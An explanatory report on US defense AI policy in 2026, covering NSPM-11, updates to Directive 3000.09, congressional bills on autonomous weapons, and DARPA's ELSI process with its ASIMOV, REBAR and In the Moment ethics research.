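In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Department responded in February and March with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions". The directive permits autonomous weapons after review, so Anthropic wanted a stricter limit on them than the Department's.

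President Trump took the Department's side of that argument in NSPM-11 on 5 June. The memorandum orders agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block or disable an AI system that troops depend on. It also orders them to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies can make exceptions for up to a year.

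The same memorandum gave the Secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review of the directive every year. The update must be consistent with the memorandum's policy that AI be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum does not mention the five principles, and its terms only partly overlap with theirs.

| The five principles | Closest language in NSPM-11 |
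|---|---|
| Responsible | Commanders and agency heads remain accountable, specifically for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties |
| Equitable | No "ideological bias"; nothing on unintended bias |
| Traceable | No direct counterpart |
| Reliable | "Reliable": performs as required under given conditions. "Robust": keeps performing outside intended conditions |
| Governable | "Controllable": people can monitor the system and take corrective action |
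| No counterpart | "Steerable": people can shape its internal behavior toward given objectives |

"Robust" restores an idea that the Department dropped from the Defense Innovation Board's wording in 2020. "Traceable" is the principle most at risk if the Department rewrites the directive around the new terms, because the memorandum's policy section does not require staff to understand how an AI system works. The Department could instead keep the principles and add the new terms, since they do not conflict.

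In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accused the administration of giving "lip service" to constitutional rights. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Secretary Hegseth to ask what the update would take into account. Horowitz, who has since left the Department, was less worried. He told NOTUS he trusted the military to put reliability first, though he thought Congress should require human judgment by law.

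The deadline was 3 September 2026. As of early December, no updated directive or news report of one had appeared in public, so the January 2023 version was still the latest public text. The Department may have missed the deadline or issued an update without releasing it. By law, it must notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain its reasons, so Congress may know more than the public does.

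### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the military. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the schedule set out in a memo of 30 November. The Department plans to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027. Creating the command requires a law, but according to the memo, without one the Secretary could "delegate available authorities as necessary".

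Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which could include buying weapons. The directive applies to every part of the Department, so the command would still need senior review for its autonomous weapons. But the directive assigns the duties to design, test and legally review weapons to the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies. If the new command develops its own weapons, the Department should give it those duties too.

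### Bills in Congress

On 8 June 2026, Senator Adam Schiff introduced S. 4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act. It would require AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to follow the five principles and the Responsible AI strategy as they stood on 1 January 2025. A Secretary could still revise either document, but a weaker version would not lower the legal standard. The bill would also put senior review into law and make a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements.

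The HALO Act is stricter than the directive in several ways. A semi-autonomous weapon would be exempt from review only if it had no *capability* to act autonomously, so a drone like the Altius might need review however the military used it. Weapons defending bases would need review if they might fire over densely populated areas. The bill would also bring back a rule that an uncrewed weapon that lost communications could not attack targets an operator had not already selected. This would stop a jammed swarm from attacking new tanks, but it would still be unclear whether the scattered tanks were "selected", because the bill copies the directive's definition of a specific target group.

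The Senate Armed Services Committee based its rules in the annual defense bill mainly on a different proposal, from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee's draft would write the review process into law and require ways for people to supervise and stop a weapon, as well as records of how it selected its targets. It would also create a database of failures and near misses, and ban using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The draft would give the Department's operational test office more work, although the Department had proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports.

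These requirements would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more concrete, but NOTUS notes that the bill does not define what that judgment would involve. A weapon could have a stop button and complete records, for example, while its operator had only two seconds to think. The House Armed Services Committee's version would require the Department to update its own directive, with fewer specifics. In the summer of 2026, the Arms Control Association said it was uncertain whether the Senate rules would win final passage.

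## How does DARPA's ELSI work relate to the principles and the directive?

The directive, and the bills that would write parts of it into law, concentrate on weapons that are nearly ready for production or already in use. DARPA usually works years earlier, when it may be unclear what the research will lead to, and it designed its ELSI process for that stage. Program managers can ignore the questions and advice that make up the process, but not the principles and the directive, which are Department policy.

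### Origins

The National Academies answered DARPA's 2010 request with *Emerging and Readily Available Technologies and National Security*, which contains a list of questions and a process for using them. The questions go well beyond a device's safety. They include whether adversaries will build it if the United States does, whether American restraint could persuade other countries to hold back, and whether domestic police use would create new problems.

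The process would begin with a quick screening of every project, classified or not. Projects that raised concerns would get a closer review, and staff would keep checking all projects as the research went on. The National Academies' *Findings and Recommendations* describes one version in which a review committee could recommend against funding a project or refer it to more senior officials. The study committee wanted the process to have a "light footprint", because large organizations tend to turn good policies into "bureaucratic checklists and mindless procedures".

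DARPA also had a practical reason to take ethics seriously. Its Policy Analysis Market was a futures market meant to predict political events. Critics feared it would give people a financial incentive to commit terrorism, and the controversy ended the project before researchers had fully explored the method.

Some program managers took up ethics on their own. Safe Genes, a program on controlling and reversing gene editing, brought scientists and others together to draft a code of ethics for research on gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. DARPA began an agency-wide effort only in 2023. That May, it requested information on eight topics, including risk frameworks, military technology with civilian uses, and how to share benefits and burdens fairly. The request was for planning only. At about the same time, DARPA's *Visiting Scholar, Ethical, Legal, and Societal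 Implications* (2023) advertised a one-year pilot post.

### What DARPA asks, and when

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond who studies accountability for accidents in war, took the post around the start of 2024. Stefanie Tompkins, then DARPA's director, called 2024 the "Year of ELSI".

Anyone proposing a DARPA program already had to answer a standard set of questions, the Heilmeier Catechism, which includes "What are the risks?" A manager can take that to mean only the risk that the technology won't work. Crootof (2024), in *Front- and Back-End Accountability for Military AI*, gives the example of a program on silent submarine drives that use magnets. Before Crootof came to DARPA, the program's manager had planned research on whether the magnetic fields would harm sea life. Crootof's job was to make it routine for managers to consider such broader risks.

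Crootof described the resulting procedure in a podcast interview, Frazier, Crootof and Patja (2024), *Rebecca Crootof on AI, DARPA, and the ELSI Framework*. While a program is still taking shape, its team holds one or more conversations with Crootof or an outside adviser who knows the subject. The timing varies because each of DARPA's six technical offices has its own procedures. The group first looks at problems that will arise during the research, such as the rules on animal experiments. Then it assumes that the program succeeds and asks who will use the technology, who will be affected, and what countermeasures an enemy will develop. The adviser and the team record the conversation and draw up recommendations, such as consulting a lawyer, changing the program's measures of success, or holding a workshop with people the technology would affect.

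Crootof said it would be a failure if managers filled in the worksheet once and considered ELSI done. Some managers came to her with a rough idea, and others came when a program was 95% complete.

### Can the process stop a program?

Crootof writes that identifying a harmful use "might scuttle a program". But the advisers she describes only make recommendations, and she mentions no veto and no procedure for when a manager disregards them. An ELSI assessment can therefore stop a program only if it persuades the manager or DARPA's leadership. Crootof considers thinking about side effects a moral duty. Nobody at DARPA is legally liable for choosing to develop a technology, and she doesn't think they should be.

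| | ELSI process | The five principles | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Research, above all before a program starts | Development, deployment and use of AI | Design through use, with senior review before formal development and before fielding |
| Form | Open questions and recommendations | General duties | Specific duties, tests and approvals |
| Who answers | The program team, with an adviser | Department personnel | Heads of services and agencies, commanders, and senior officials for the review |
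| If the answer is bad | The manager may change the program, drop it or carry on | The text sets no consequence | A weapon that fails senior review may not go ahead, unless the Deputy Secretary has waived the review |

The content overlaps most on reliability. In her list, Crootof asks how people are supposed to use a technology and what could make it malfunction, and the "reliable" principle requires defined uses and testing. Her question about the training users will need is close to "traceable", which requires staff to understand the system. Asking what constraints to build in could lead to the off switch that "governable" calls for.

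Other questions on the list have no counterpart in the principles: how someone might misuse or weaponize the technology, who gets the benefits and who bears the risks, and what would happen if DARPA didn't build it. "Equitable" covers only unintended bias in AI. A face-recognition system that worked equally well on everyone would satisfy it, but an ELSI adviser could still ask what a repressive government would do with a copy. The ELSI process also applies to technologies that don't involve AI, such as the submarine drive.

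Unlike DARPA's ELSI work, the principles apply for as long as the Department uses a system. DARPA can recommend rules for using an invention, but it cannot control whether anyone follows those rules once another organization takes the invention over.

### Does the directive reach DARPA's research?

The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 applies to DARPA's research, though mostly without the senior review. It covers design and development as well as use at all defense agencies, with no general exemption for research. An agency's director may consider supporting an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon only if it is technically feasible, lawful and consistent with the directive's standards, which include the five AI ethics principles.

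Senior review first applies at formal development. DARPA normally hands its work over before then, so most of its weapons research probably never reaches the senior reviewers while DARPA is running it.

The exception would be a prototype that went straight to the troops, which would need review before fielding unless exempt. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, DARPA has experimented with four ground robots that detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats. The experiment would not count as fielding, but the directive's design rules would apply if the robots were a weapon system.

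Much of DARPA's work on autonomy is outside the directive, because the directive excludes unarmed vehicles, cyber tools and anything else that isn't a weapon. Software that recognizes trucks may end up in a missile, but there is no weapon to review until someone starts to design the missile.

By the time senior officials see a weapon, its designers may have already decided whether it can produce explanations or records of its decisions. An ELSI adviser can raise these questions while the design is still easy to change. Tompkins expressed a similar idea in DefenseScoop's *DARPA moves to mitigate possible unintended consequences of AI* (2024), where she said that DARPA's programs should give policymakers "the information they need to actually craft policy".

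### ASIMOV: turning the principles into scores

Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) is the DARPA program most directly linked to the Department's principles. According to DARPA's *ASIMOV*, the program aims to measure how ethically difficult a use of autonomy is and how ready a given system is to handle it. DARPA invited proposals in January 2024 and had awarded seven contracts by that December (DARPA, 2024). ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025) reports that one went to academics at Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales.

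ASIMOV starts from the five principles. In *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, Keller refers to a document that lays them out, most likely the 2022 Responsible AI strategy. He compares the planned benchmarks to technology readiness levels, a widely used scale of how mature a technology is. Crootof imagines engineers and diplomats agreeing on what "Traceable Readiness Level 5" means.

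The directive requires the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who oversees DARPA, to work with the Chief Digital and AI Office on "concrete, testable requirements" for applying the principles to weapons. ASIMOV could supply the tests, but neither office has to use them under the directive.

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) presents a DARPA-funded benchmark released in May 2026. The paper does not name ASIMOV, but the work is probably part of it because it measures "ethical difficulty" and readiness. The benchmark breaks the five principles down into 43 attributes, then 121 behaviors, and finally 135 things that a computer can check in a simulation, such as whether a drone detected a particular vehicle.

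A tester describes a mission in ordinary English. A language model turns the description into settings for a simulator, and other software produces variants with different weather, GPS quality or numbers of bystanders. Each check then gets a difficulty score from 0 to 100. For spotting vehicles, the score depends on the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude, and it equals the difficulty of the easiest of the four. A dark and foggy scene without rain therefore counts as easy. This rule is cautious because it prevents a drone from getting credit for handling bad weather in general when it has handled only fog.

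If the drone passes a check, it scores that check's difficulty. The score for a group of checks is the lowest among those it passed, and a separate "confidence" figure gives the share it passed. A system can therefore score higher by failing an easy check. In one worked example, a system passes three checks with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50, so it scores 30 with 100% confidence. On a second run it fails the easiest check, which raises its score to 50 and lowers its confidence to about 67%, so a commander who looked only at the score would prefer the worse run.

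Diller and colleagues tried the benchmark on a simple drone program that searches for military equipment such as a mobile radar, using 215 simulated configurations. The drone was good at telling civilians from enemies and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in easy scenarios, and the team concluded that it should not be deployed where bystanders are likely. A test of accuracy alone would not have revealed this problem, because the drone marked targets near civilians it had correctly identified.

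A test of one simple drone in a simulator provides little evidence about the Department's real systems. It is also debatable how much of this is ethics. In the vehicle example, the "ethical difficulty" is poor visibility. That matters because misidentification can kill people, but a drone with a perfect view can still face a hard choice. A simulation also can't show whether a physical kill switch works, as Diller and colleagues acknowledge, and a working switch is central to the "governable" principle.

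### In the Moment: whose judgment should a machine copy?

In the Moment deals with decisions that experts disagree about. Its test case is battlefield triage, where a medic must choose which casualties to treat first. The researchers try to identify the attributes that make people trust a human decision-maker, express them in a form a computer can use, and measure how closely an algorithm matches a trusted person. DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide?* lists contractors and ELSI advisers among its contributors, so outside advice has been part of the program.

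As Crootof describes it, the evaluation tests whether people become more willing to delegate decisions to an AI that shares their values. Greater willingness would not show that more patients survive, since a medic might trust a machine that makes the same mistakes as the medic.

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray, Leung and colleagues, 2024) shows one way to do the matching. The team, which included In the Moment researchers, gave language models multiple-choice triage questions and instructions on how to decide. One instruction told the model to show "low protocol focus", meaning it could break a rule that would lead to a worse outcome. Another told it to be fair and disregard personal relationships, group membership and social status. The model then explained its reasoning and chose an answer.

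This fits awkwardly with the "equitable" principle, because fairness here is only one of several attributes a user can ask for. *ALIGN* (2025), which describes a DARPA-funded tool for building and comparing such decision-makers, acknowledges that the tool isn't designed to detect biases inherited from the underlying language model, and that swapping in another model may reduce or worsen them.

The *ALIGN* team kept a log of its design decisions, which is the kind of record that the Department's "traceable" principle calls for. The team was also "considering" the Department's Responsible AI Toolkit, which suggests that its contract didn't require the team to use it. Directive 3000.09 wouldn't impose that requirement either, because it covers weapon systems and a triage aid isn't one.

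### Objections to the process

Nobody has to take the advice, which is an obvious weakness. The National Academies committee expected staff to pay "lip service" to ethics if their leaders only declared it important. It suggested making someone outside the project team responsible for ELSI, citing companies whose safety engineers report to their own managers and can appeal to a project leader's superiors. DARPA's visiting scholar had a wide remit, but Crootof describes no such power.

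Crootof's main answer is that good advice can be adopted even when the advisers have no veto. Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy, or URSA, was a program to help troops distinguish threats from other people in cities. Its ELSI working group recommended a more explainable system and an interface less likely to bias the operator, and the contractors welcomed these recommendations as good engineering. In the podcast, Crootof recalls serving on a working group for what appears to be the same program. DARPA had planned to give the group's advice to only one of two sets of developers, but dropped the comparison because the developers tended to want all the advice. The contractor that adopted the most advice was the only one to meet every technical target.

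This is encouraging, but the abandoned comparison would have been the real test, because a strong team may be better both at taking advice and at meeting targets. URSA also shows only what happens when ethical and engineering goals align. A veto would matter when they conflict, for example if the feature that made a sensor useful to soldiers also made it ideal for spying on civilians. Crootof gives no example of a program that DARPA dropped on ELSI grounds, though there may be some, since she wasn't allowed to discuss programs that were still taking shape.

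Another objection is that an ethicist in a weapons agency makes its weapons look more acceptable without making them less harmful. The National Academies report gives this some support, since it argued that a good ethical reputation can raise public support for a project whatever its scientific merit, and offered that as a reason for agencies to act. Crootof concedes that DARPA "might seem an odd place" for someone with her interests, and that good intentions can end badly. She took the job because she believes that careful design can prevent some harm, even in "weapons research and development". She also argues that careful design is no substitute for compensating civilians, who often get nothing under current law after a lawful strike or an accident. Outsiders could judge the objection better if DARPA published its assessments once programs had begun, with the classified parts removed.

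The Institute for Progress, a think tank, made a different criticism in its reply to DARPA's 2023 request. *How DARPA Can Proactively Shape Emerging Technologies* (2023) argues that ELSI debates focus too much on what an agency can do about one technology at a time. Companies now do much of the leading research, and their products are cheap to copy, so DARPA has less influence than before. The think tank wanted DARPA to pay for safety work that companies neglect, offer prizes with other funders, and help spread good practices.

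DARPA does some of this. Intrinsic Cognitive Security, for instance, is meant to find ways to protect augmented-reality headsets in general before insecure designs become standard, and ASIMOV's benchmarks could be useful to any developer. Crootof's list of questions also covers how much risk a program would add to what existing technology already allows. But events since 2023 have strengthened the criticism, because no DARPA program manager was in a position to ask these questions while private companies were designing the language models that the Department now buys.

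### The process since 2024

DARPA planned to appoint a second visiting scholar. *Visiting Scholar, Ethical, Legal, and Societal Implications* (DARPA, 2024) advertised the post for 2025, and Crootof said in July 2024 that interviews were under way. But DARPA does not appear to have named a second scholar publicly, and it is unclear whether anyone took the job. The advertisement also mentioned "ELSI Advisors" and an "ELSI Facilitator", so the work no longer rested on one person. One person could hardly have handled it for long, because DARPA starts about 50 programs a year.

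DARPA also has a new director. Stephen Winchell took over in May 2025, after running an AI and autonomy portfolio elsewhere in the Department and serving as chief engineer of Project Maven (DARPA, 2025). That background doesn't show what he thinks of ELSI. Still, Tompkins had championed the process, and the National Academies warned that without visible support from the top "little will happen".

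The ethics research has continued since her term ended. *ALIGN* appeared in July 2025 and the drone benchmark in May 2026. However, DARPA had awarded the ASIMOV contracts before Winchell arrived, so papers like these are weak evidence that new programs still get an ELSI assessment. ASIMOV was to last 24 months, which end in December 2026 if counted from the announcement of the contracts.
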